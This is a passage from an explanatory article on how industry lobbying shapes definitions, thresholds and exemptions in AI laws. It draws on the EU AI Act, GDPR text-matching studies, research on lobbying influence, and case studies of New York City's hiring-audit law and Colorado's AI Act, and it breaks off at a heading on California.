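# How industry lobbying shapes exemptions and definitions in AI legislation

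## What a technology law covers, and who lobbies over it

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set duties for the people and companies that build, sell or use AI systems. These duties can include testing a system, keeping records of it, telling people that they are dealing with a machine, or giving up some uses altogether. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was the first comprehensive law of this kind. The United States has no federal equivalent, and its states have moved first. In 2025 virtually every state had an AI bill, according to *State Legislation*, a page kept by the technology trade group CCIA. Companies lobby over these laws by meeting, writing to and advising the people who draft them and vote on them. They argue for or against regulation in general, and they also try to influence a few clauses, often near the start of the text, that determine who must follow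 the rest.

Definitions, thresholds, exemptions and knowledge standards set a technology law's scope, meaning the systems, uses and companies it binds. A statutory definition sets what a word covers in the law, which may differ from its ordinary meaning, so "AI system" may leave out a program that most people would call AI. A threshold is a number above which a duty applies, such as yearly revenue or the computing power used to train a model. An exemption, or carve-out, releases a use, product or company that the law would otherwise cover. A knowledge standard sets what a company must know before a duty applies. For instance, a duty to protect children may apply only when the company actually knows that a user is a child, or also when it should have known.

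Enforcement clauses specify who may bring a case, whether a regulator, a state's attorney general, or the injured person. American lawyers call an injured person's right to sue a private right of action. Enforcement clauses don't change what the law covers, but they do change how much that coverage matters.

A law can leave something unregulated either by defining its terms narrowly or by exempting it. Suppose a town bans vehicles from its park. If the by-law defines a vehicle as something with a motor, the ban does not apply to bicycles. If it defines a vehicle as anything on wheels but exempts bicycles ridden below walking pace, a cyclist who rides faster loses the exemption. In a dispute, whoever claims an exemption usually has to prove that it applies. Exemptions are also easier for an outsider to spot, because the text names what is exempt. A narrow definition does not list what it excludes,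 and it limits every duty in the law that uses the term.

### An invented hiring law and 1,000 employers

A hypothetical law might read, "An employer that uses an AI system to decide whom to hire must test the system every year for discrimination and publish the result." Of 1,000 hypothetical employers, 400 read every application by hand and 600 use software to score, rank or reject applications. An ordinary reader would assume that the law binds all 600.

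Lawmakers then add five clauses.

| Clause | Employers who drop out | Employers still bound | Final number if lawmakers leave out only this clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI system" means software that learns from data, not software that follows hand-written rules | 150 | 450 | 40 |
| "Decide" means that no person reviews the result | 300 | 150 | 90 |
| Threshold: the duty starts at 50 employees | 90 | 60 | 75 |
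| Exemption for employers that a bank or hospital regulator already supervises | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| Knowledge standard: the employer must know that the software scores applicants | 15 | 30 | 45 |

Thirty employers remain, one in twenty of the 600, and the sentence that imposes the duty has not changed by a word.

The second column is a poor guide to each clause's effect, because its figures depend on the order in which the clauses are applied. If the threshold came first, it would remove 360 employers instead of 90, yet the final number would still be 30. The last column is a better measure, though it assumes that each clause keeps the same share of employers whatever else the law contains. Those shares are three quarters, one third, two fifths, three quarters and two thirds, which multiply to one twentieth. On that assumption, the definition of "decide" matters most, since without it the law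 would bind three times as many employers. A lobbyist who could make only one request would therefore ask for that definition.

All five clauses have a reasonable defence. Anyone can read a hand-written rule and see whether it discriminates. A recruiter who reviews a ranking can overrule it, a firm of ten people may not be able to afford a yearly test, and a bank already answers to an examiner. It also seems harsh to punish an employer for a feature that the vendor turned on without notice. But each defence has a weakness. For example, the recruiter may approve every ranking unread, the bank's examiner may look at loans but never at hiring, and a knowledge standard rewards employers who deliberately don't ask what their software does.

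A technology law also determines who can enforce it. If only the attorney general can sue, and the office can manage one case a year, an employer that ignores the law has about a one in thirty chance of being sued each year. The chance is probably higher if rejected applicants can sue, though they first have to find out that software rejected them.

### Where the text can change

Lobbyists can shape a law's wording from before a bill exists until well after it passes. Before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, took advice from an expert group it had set up in 2018. Industry held 37 of the 56 seats, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, an account by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power. SOMO argues that the group's make-up led to the Act's basic design, which treats AI as a product and leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies.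 The seat count is solid, but the causal claim is weaker because the EU had already regulated machinery and toys this way for decades.

In an American legislature, a bill usually goes next to a committee, which can rewrite a definition before most members have seen the bill. In March 2026, NetChoice, a trade group of online businesses, gave a Connecticut committee testimony against SB 5, a broad AI bill (NetChoice, 2026). It argued that the state's consumer-protection and privacy statutes already dealt with the risks, and it asked legislators to pass only the bill's educational parts. If they had agreed, a bill would still have passed, but without the duties in SB 5.

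EU laws go through one more stage, in which the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each settle a position and then negotiate a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues, which the Commission also attends. During the AI Act's passage, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft travelled to Europe to see senior policymakers, and France, Germany and Italy later turned against strict binding rules for general-purpose models such as GPT. SOMO presents the shift as a result of the lobbying, though the three governments also had domestic AI companies to consider.

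Governors in the United States can influence a bill's wording by threatening to veto it. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments in its next session, so the law that takes effect can differ from the bill legislators first passed.

After a law passes, agencies write rules that fill in its terms, and regulators publish guidance on how they read them. Guidance seldom binds a court, but companies plan around it. Trade groups also challenge laws in court. NetChoice, for example, lists suits against a Maryland tax on digital services and against Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. A legislature can also reopen a law it has passed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen parts of the AI Act and of EU privacy law. According to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the campaign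 groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, companies made up 114 of the 138 attendees at the five workshops the Commission held while drafting the package, and civil society organisations made up 9. The workshops were "reality checks" on how the rules worked in practice, which explains some of the imbalance because companies have to comply with the rules, but not all of it, because the people the rules protect also have practical experience of them.

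### The trade groups and their opponents

A trade group is an association that companies fund to represent them, including before lawmakers. Several repeatedly take part in disputes over AI bills, and their memberships overlap.

NetChoice represents online businesses and is the most willing of these groups to sue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has represented technology and communications firms for more than fifty years, and its *Board of Directors & Executives* includes people from Google, Amazon, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar. BSA, or the Software Alliance, represents makers of business software such as Microsoft and Salesforce. These firms sell to other companies, so they have a stake in how a law splits duties between the firm that builds a system and the firm that uses it. TechNet's leaders include executives from Google, Amazon, Intuit, Box and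 Nasdaq. Chamber of Progress is a younger group whose founding backers included Amazon, Facebook and Google, according to *Amazons DC Influence Operation* (2023) by Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes Chamber of Progress. OpenAI and Apple have since become partners. The US Chamber of Commerce represents businesses of every kind, including employers, shops and banks that use AI but don't make it.

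Google is in four of these groups, counting NetChoice. A company in that position can sign a moderate letter while an association it funds asks for more.

In Brussels, it is sometimes hard to tell a trade group from an independent voice. SOMO describes the Connected Commerce Council, which sent members of the European Parliament voting advice in the name of small businesses during debate on an earlier law, the Digital Markets Act. When journalists called the signatories, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the council and Google funded its EU work, a partnership the council says it discloses on its website. ACT | The App Association, which says it represents small developers, gets most of its money from Apple and denies that sponsors have any say over its positions. Think tanks with technology funding give a similar answer. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation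 told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. That may well be true, but companies may still choose to fund analysts who already agree with them.

Consumer and digital-rights organisations are on the other side. Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and Issue One work mainly in the United States, while Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Access Now focus on Brussels. These groups produce most of the published figures on lobbying. They benefit when the figures are large, but they take most of them from official filings that anyone can check.

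### How much lobbying there is

The fullest count for Washington comes from Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal disclosure forms for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres, and found 3,570 people who had lobbied on at least one of these in 2025. That is 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% (1,332 people) in 2022. Because many lobbyists work for several clients, they also counted lobbyist-client pairings, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

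Software and services firms accounted for only 1,448 of the 5,016 corporate pairings. The American Hospital Association and Walmart each had 28 lobbyists on the list, and the electric utilities' association had 38. A broad AI law would bind these organisations as users, and they have their own reasons to want an exemption for their sector.

Spending has also grown. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any Big Tech firm. The companies do not all lobby for the same outcome, and POGO notes that some AI companies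 favour more oversight.

LobbyControl added up the Brussels lobbying budgets of companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. The 23 in technology declared a total of €73 million in 2026, 58% more than in 2020 and more than the largest spenders in finance, energy or chemicals. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports a wider count of €151 million a year for the whole technology industry. Since the 2024 European election, Google has had 302 meetings with EU policymakers, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company, according to a *Financial Times* analysis summarised in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). Size explains part of that, but American firms also get more meetings each. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) cites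 5.5 Commission meetings per registered American company since the start of 2025, against 2.4 for European ones.

All these figures are rough measures of AI lobbying. Public Citizen's headcount gives equal weight to a lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year and one who worked on nothing else. It also misses anyone who spent the year on data centres but wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form. Spending is even harder to measure. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $92 million in the first three quarters of 2025 from clients that listed AI among their issues, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025). Filers need not divide their fees by issue, so that total includes some fees for work on tax or trade. It also excludes what companies spent on their own lobbying staff.

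The EU register has a different weakness because it is voluntary and carries no fines. LobbyControl suspects widespread under-reporting, but most corrections so far have lowered the totals. After the two campaign groups complained in 2025, the register's staff changed entries worth €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that consisted of additions, and the rest came from entries that the staff reduced or removed. LobbyControl now removes implausibly high entries before adding up the rest and uses the bottom of each declared range, so its €73 million total is more likely too low than too high. Meeting counts are also incomplete. The figure of 5.5 meetings per American company that Kitson cites covers only meetings with the Commission, not contact with members of the Parliament.

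Lobbying counts leave out political donations, grants to think tanks and the cost of lawsuits. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That is nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026. For AI law, the largest gap is probably state lobbying. Public Citizen's count covers only federal filings, but states have passed most of the laws whose definitions and exemptions are in dispute, and each state has its own disclosure rules.

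Federal lobbying forms also don't record what a lobbyist asked for. Filers name the bill or topic, but they don't have to state their position or the wording they want added or removed. To show that a company's lobbying changed a definition, a researcher needs the drafts, letters and amendments.

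## How influence on a law's text can be shown

Three claims about a lobbyist are easy to confuse, even with access to every draft, letter and amendment. Access means that the lobbyist met the people who write the law. Agreement means that those people already wanted what the lobbyist wanted. Influence means that the text would have been different without the lobbyist. Access is by far the easiest to document, so journalists often report it as influence.

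In May 2026 the ITI Institute, an offshoot of a technology trade group, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of meetings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that two members of the House published a draft AI bill four days after the aides returned. The draft would stop states from passing new AI rules for three years, which the companies wanted. The trip proves that the companies had access to the aides, but it is weak evidence that they influenced the bill. The draft was 269 pages long, so most of it must have existed before the trip. It also requires outside safety audits twice a year, although the trade group had lobbied for voluntary safety standards. The aides may have favoured a bar on state rules all along, or earlier meetings may have persuaded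 them.

### Requested, matched and attributed changes

Lobbying influenced a law's text if the text would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers can only collect evidence of influence, which comes in three grades. A change is *requested* if industry asked for it, for example in a letter, testimony or a marked-up draft. It is *matched* if the final text follows the request. It is *attributed* if, according to documents or people involved, the request caused the change.

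A request shows only what a company wanted. A match between the request and the law's text is better evidence, but the lawmaker may have wanted the same thing from the start. Attribution by a witness is the strongest evidence, though lobbyists like to take credit in front of clients and lawmakers like to deny that anyone else wrote their bills. An email written at the time is therefore usually better evidence than an interview given later.

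A company's wording must also appear in the final law to count as a match. Many studies find such wording in an amendment, but most amendments fail, so a copied amendment shows only that a lawmaker took up the company's request.

### Comparing the words

The best-known attempt to find copied wording concerned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Commission proposed in January 2012. Max Schrems, a privacy campaigner, noticed that amendments from several members of the European Parliament resembled papers by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. The website LobbyPlag then compared lobbying papers, some of them leaked, with the amendments and marked shared passages. The site had found 64 identical passages when The Daily Dot wrote about it.

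Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints on our data privacy* (2013) reports that 19 MEPs had tabled copied text. Malcolm Harbour, a British Conservative, had tabled the most amendments containing it, with 14. Open Rights Group's *LobbyPlag brief* (2020) gives these as 25.45% of his amendments. That figure implies he had tabled only 55 in all, so it is less precise than it sounds.

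Some of the copied text concerned the law's scope. Harbour and a colleague proposed a definition of pseudonymous data, which nobody can tie to a person without additional information, so that it would get weaker protection. Their wording matched the American Chamber of Commerce's except for an added clause about the "disproportionate amount of time, expense and effort" needed to identify someone. Open Rights Group thought the addition was worse than the original. Either the two MEPs went further than the lobbyists had asked, or the clause came from a paper that LobbyPlag did not have.

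Harbour told Hastings (2013), in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*, that he had consulted widely and tabled the amendments he thought would most improve the draft. The website's founder, Marco Maas, told Hastings about a German MEP who had no idea where the wording of one of his amendments had come from. Text matching cannot distinguish an MEP who agreed with the wording he copied, as Harbour said he did, from one who did not know its source. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, also pointed out that a striking number of amendments came from privacy groups, and that a list of copied passages leaves out motive and context.

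The copied amendments also had less effect on the Parliament's position than one might expect from their number. MEPs submitted 3,998 amendments, and *What drives the European Parliament* (Moulonguet, 2016) reports a parliamentary official's estimate that 90% came from industry. Yet in March 2014 the Parliament voted by 621 to 10 for a text that was stricter than the Commission's proposal in several respects, including higher fines. After interviewing MEPs, their assistants, officials and lobbyists, Moulonguet credits this mainly to the civil liberties committee, which led on the file, and to its Green rapporteur, Jan Philipp Albrecht, who drafted most of the compromises himself. How they handled the amendments mattered more in this case than the volume of lobbying, and a weaker rapporteur might have let more of the industry's proposals through.

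The largest American text-matching study was *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), by *USA TODAY*, *The Arizona Republic* and the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills, drafts that interest groups offer to legislators, and used a program to compare them with nearly a million bills introduced between 2010 and October 2018. If a bill shared a keyword and a string of at least six words with a model bill, the program gave the pair a score of up to 100, based on the longest shared passage and the number of shared strings. The reporters counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

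The reporters found at least 10,000 bills copied from model legislation, of which more than 2,100 became law. More than 4,000 benefited industry. These are probably underestimates, because many groups keep their models private and the program could not detect bills that reworded a model's idea. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below the cut-off were also copies. But a success rate of about one in five shows influence only if similar bills not copied from models pass less often.

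The same method is now used in disputes over AI law. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an article-by-article comparison of the Digital Omnibus with requests from large technology companies. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the comparison as an allegation. Even if every match is accurate, the comparison can show only what the Commission took up, because the Omnibus was still a proposal.

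### Following a request into an amendment

*Buying Amendments* (McKay 2019) links each interest group's requests to the corresponding legislation instead of searching for shared words. It uses the written comments that nearly 900 groups sent to the US Senate Finance Committee in 2009, while the committee was working on the health reform that became the Affordable Care Act. Groups that gave money to senators got more of what they wanted, and the relationship was particularly strong for amendments that individual senators proposed in committee.

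McKay argues that money matters most when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. Many exemptions fit that description, since a few words can release one industry from a duty and hardly anyone else will read them. However, most of the amendments linked to money never reached the bill, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. Donors may also have given to senators who already agreed with them, in which case the money did not buy their support.

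Groups without much money can also influence a law's text. In *Statutes and Special Interests*, Carlson (2025) compared the testimony of 2,137 witnesses on 108 bills about Native American affairs with the amendments that members of Congress then proposed. Some of the amendments contained language identical to the testimony. Carlson concludes that the witnesses persuaded legislators to introduce the amendments, and that underrepresented groups can use hearings to change the law.

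### Comments and final rules

American agencies leave a better record of influence than legislatures do. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments, and must consider them before issuing the final rule. A researcher can therefore compare what the agency proposed, what each commenter asked for, and what the agency adopted.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, compares almost 1,700 comments with changes to more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies tended to change their rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that other commenters wanted. This pattern of matched changes doesn't cover anything that happened before an agency published its proposal, when the best-connected companies may do most of their lobbying.

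Later research is less clear-cut. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Alexander Love of 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Love thinks agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. Computer analyses of large sets of comments have found at best weak links between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

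Tran and colleagues' own study, from November 2026, is about AI and measures what commenters supplied to regulators, not what they got. The researchers found 40 federal dockets, the files in which agencies collect comments, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. They narrowed the 13,698 comments in these dockets to 2,664 by dropping those under two pages, mass-campaign copies and supplementary attachments. A language model then extracted the sources that each comment cited. It scored between 0.81 and 0.86, where 1 means no errors, on 101 comments that the researchers had marked up by hand.

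Among comments of equal length, those from universities, governments, civil society organisations and trade groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate, while businesses mostly cited websites. These results run against the idea that companies swamp regulators with technical evidence, a danger that the law professor Wendy Wagner calls information capture. Trade groups cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave the legal argument to their associations.

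Commenters of all kinds often cited themselves, and 38 of the 779 organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Businesses didn't cite themselves reliably more often than others, but when they cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture. That seems right for cited evidence, but a company's most valuable information may have no citation. If a developer tells an agency how its model works or what a test would cost, the agency may have nobody else to ask. The researchers also left out reports that commenters attached to their submissions. They acknowledge that they can't tell how the citations affected regulators, and many of the dockets have not led to any regulation, so those dockets have no final text to compare. Their weakest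 claim is that civil society groups are "honest brokers" who widen a regulator's choices, since a group can cite forty sources that all support the same position.

### Asking the people involved

Interviews can uncover conversations that left no written record. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry shapes it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Text matching would detect almost no agenda-setting, because it happens before there is a text. But the experts were describing an overall pattern, and the figures count how many of them named a channel, not how often it worked. To attribute a particular clause to industry influence, a researcher needs an account from someone who was present when it was discussed.

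Reporters for the model-bill investigation interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew that they had sponsored model legislation, while 20 didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Joe Haveman, a Michigan state senator, was unusually frank about a bill to shield one company from asbestos claims. A lobbyist had approached him, and he agreed with the draft when he saw it. "Somebody targeted me, and I had to do it," he said. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office emailed legislative lawyers a document from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, and asked that it be "drafted as stated". The email is strong evidence of where the bill's wording came from, though the bill didn't pass.

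### Lobbying as help for allies

Haveman agreed with the lobbyist, so his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that lobbying works by pressure. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that such agreement is normal. In their view, lobbyists mostly give information, political intelligence and labour to legislators who already share their goals but lack the time to pursue them, rather than buying votes or changing minds.

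Suppose a legislator's office works 50 hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI. If a lobbyist does five hours of that work, the office has the equivalent of 55 hours, and if its priorities stay the same it will put 11 into AI and 44 into everything else. Four of the five added hours therefore go to other subjects. The lobbyist does better by matching the office's effort, for example by developing an amendment with a staff member. If every hour the office spends on AI brings an hour of help, its 10 hours produce 20 hours' worth of work, and the legislator has a reason to move staff over from other issues. Hall and Deardorff call lobbying a matching grant for this reason.

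Hall and Deardorff's theory explains why lobbyists spend so much time with people who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is persuasion. It also explains why legislators welcome think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to offer. The rival theory, that donors buy votes, can imply implausibly low prices. Hall and Deardorff cite a study in which farm groups seemed to win votes on the 1985 farm bill with about $180 in extra contributions.

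If lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them, they should concentrate on their strongest allies and largely ignore the undecided, and those allies should then work harder on the issue without changing their positions. If they mainly persuade, they should approach undecided legislators, whose positions should then change. Testing this requires a record of what the legislator thought before first meeting the lobbyist, such as an earlier bill or a campaign promise. Hall and Deardorff do expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has only weak views, a public vote is likely and its outcome is in doubt. These conditions seldom occur together, and rarely in the committee stage, where many definitions are worked out.

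Lobbying can change a law even when the legislator already agrees with the lobbyist, though critics of lobbying sometimes treat such agreement as a complete defence. If a legislator wanted an exemption but would never have found the time to draft it, the lobbyist's work is the reason it exists, even though nobody behaved corruptly. Hall and Deardorff see a problem of equality here, because groups that can afford lobbyists get more of their allies' time. In AI, those groups are mostly companies and their associations.

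### Influence and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation is generally acquired by industry and operates "primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Showing capture requires evidence both that the industry changed the rule and that the public is worse off for it. An exemption for banks that already answer to an examiner might result from lobbying and still be sensible. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter makes the related point that a rule's match with one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

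Capture can also lead to more regulation, if large companies want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Dickinson thinks that Google and Facebook are likely to shape any law written specifically for their technology, and he would rather rely on general law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also opposes a central AI regulator, partly because many interest groups could try to capture it. It plays down the danger from technology companies, saying they have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors. It sees more danger from professions that AI threatens, such as law and medicine, which might use a regulator to protect themselves. Both are arguments against creating new rules, and they do little to address the risk under an existing law, where a company can gain simply by getting itself excluded from the definition. The experts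 whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were mainly concerned about missing, weak or lopsided regulation.

### One exemption with two supporters

Suppose the invented hiring law is before a state senate. A trade group of software vendors asks for an exemption for employers with fewer than 50 staff, because exempt customers are easier to sell to. The bill's sponsor, who used to run a hardware shop and has always supported small businesses, asks for the same exemption. The exemption passes, so the final text matches what the industry requested, and a campaign group could truthfully report that the industry got what it wanted. Showing that the industry caused the change would take other evidence from the record, because the sponsor might have sought the exemption anyway.

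| What a researcher finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The sponsor's draft already exempted firms under 50 before the trade group wrote | Agreement, with no sign that the group changed this clause |
| The sponsor's draft said 20, and the group asked for 50 | A matched change, but only for firms with 20 to 49 staff |
| The final text repeats an odd detail from the group's letter, such as leaving out contractors when counting staff | The group probably supplied the words, though the sponsor may have wanted them |
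| A committee lawyer's email says the number went up at the group's request | An attributed change |
| The sponsor says she would have dropped the exemption if the group had not found her the votes | An attributed change, through help and not persuasion |

If none of these turns up, comparing similar bills in other states may help. Suppose small-firm exemptions pass in 16 of 20 bills where no trade group asks for one, and in 18 of 20 where one does. Then about two of those 18 exemptions are due to the request, and a match between a group's request and a bill's text is weak evidence of influence. If exemptions passed in only 4 of the 20 bills without a request, about 14 of the 18 would be due to the request. This calculation assumes that trade groups don't choose states where they expect to win, but they probably do.

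Real records can be just as ambiguous. During the GDPR debate, two trade groups, the American Chamber of Commerce and DigitalEurope, submitted identical wording to reduce fines, and three British Conservatives tabled it in three committees. Comparing the texts cannot show which group persuaded them, or whether they needed persuading. In the hiring case, the sponsor and the trade group might each have been able to secure the exemption alone. Removing either one would then have changed nothing, but it would be odd to conclude that neither mattered. Without an earlier draft or a witness, the exemption should stay rated "matched".

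## When software counts as making a decision

In the invented hiring law, the clause that exempted the most employers said that software "decides" only when no person reviews the result. Real American laws on AI in hiring, credit, housing and health care depend on a similar clause. Software usually scores, ranks or recommends, and a person acts on the result, so lawmakers have to settle how much the software must contribute before their rules apply. New York City, Colorado and California each wrote a test for this and later narrowed it.

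### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, forbids employers to use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool favours each sex and ethnic group. In one of the city's examples, a tool gives above-median scores to 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.82. The employer must publish these figures and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

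The New York City Administrative Code (2021) covers hiring and promotion software if its score, classification or recommendation serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", but does not define "substantially". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, limited the phrase in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that gives the score 30% of the weight and an interview another 30% is therefore outside the law. According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the rule appears to let employers skip the audit in such cases.

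The department published two drafts before the final rule. It said it had changed the tool's definition "to ensure greater focus" in response to public comments, but it did not specify whose. The commenters included employers, software developers and advocacy groups. The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposed definition was narrower than the council had intended. After the second round of comments, the department also widened its definition of machine learning and related techniques, so the changes did not all favour employers.

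### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered consequential decisions in education, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services, as well as hiring. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), an AI system was high-risk if it made one of these decisions or was a "substantial factor" in making one. (The EU also has a high-risk class, but with a different list of uses.) A substantial factor was something an AI system generated that "assists in making" the decision and is "capable of altering" its outcome, so a system could qualify without actually changing any decision.

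Developers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system every year, and let people appeal against adverse decisions.

Colorado's lobbying records are more informative than the federal forms because they include each client's position. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a page that tracks the bill, lists the security company ADT and the ACLU of Colorado as "amending" and Amazon as "monitoring". The records don't include the wording each client wanted. The substance of the bill's main test didn't change during the session. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L.001* (2024) already required a factor that assisted in making the decision and could alter it, and its *SB205 Second Reading Amendment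 L.003* (2024), from the Senate floor, only laid out the same test as a list.

*Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) is a copy of the act that the trade group BSA marked up with its preferred wording. It is dated 18 December 2024, seven months after the governor signed the act. BSA struck out "assists in making", changed "capable of altering" to "alters", and limited the high-risk class to systems specifically designed or modified to make consequential decisions. It also removed the duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general, but kept the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programme and the yearly assessments.

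In May 2025 Senator Robert Rodriguez, the act's main sponsor, introduced a bill to narrow it, but the bill died at the end of the session. Pluribus News' *AI regulation faces mounting hurdles* reports that the changes did not go far enough for many in the technology sector. Representative Brianna Titone, the House sponsor, said that the state's venture capital community was still unhappy after months of negotiation. Her account is direct evidence that industry opposition helped defeat the bill, although a sponsor has reason to blame opponents.

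Governor Jared Polis called a special session for August 2025, partly to consider changes to the act. Legislators again failed to agree on the substance and only moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that Polis signed the delay on 28 August. The act never took effect. x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026. The attorney general had also confirmed he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

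The replacement, SB 26-189, went through the legislature in less than two weeks. It was introduced on 1 May, passed its final votes 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and was signed on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Software counts under the law if it "materially influences" a consequential decision. Its output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 26-189*, 2026). ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's analysis, calls this test "somewhat narrower" than the old one because it requires an actual effect on the outcome.

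The duties shrank much more than the definition. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by EPIC, a privacy group that criticises the change, reports that it removed the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Deployers must still tell people that they use the software, explain its part in an adverse decision within 30 days, and let people correct their data. They must also offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that x.AI's challenge could delay it.

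This is a matched change, because BSA had asked for a test based on what the software does to the outcome and the 2026 law has one. The evidence that BSA caused the change is weaker. The new definition appears almost word for word in the Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a draft bill from March, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) credits a bipartisan committee's report with the changes. BSA's markup also cannot explain the removal of the impact assessments, because it had kept them. The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026) calls the bill "business-backed", but legislators were also under pressure from a lawsuit and a court order.

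The signed law contains some exemptions that were not in the March draft. Most of the law no longer applies to hospitals, doctors and health insurers that federal health-privacy law covers, except when they make employment decisions. Insurers that follow a separate state statute on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. The 2024 act had already made allowances for insurers and health providers. The signed law lists health care among its subjects but exempts most of the organisations that provide it. Hospitals must still give patients a general notice about advanced technology and explain software-based decisions on financial help.

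Other late changes went against companies. The final law gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can seek penalties, down from 90 in the March draft. It also voids contract terms that make one company pay for another's discrimination through such software. But only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and the legislature gave that office $46,190 and two fifths of a full-time post for the first year.

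### California

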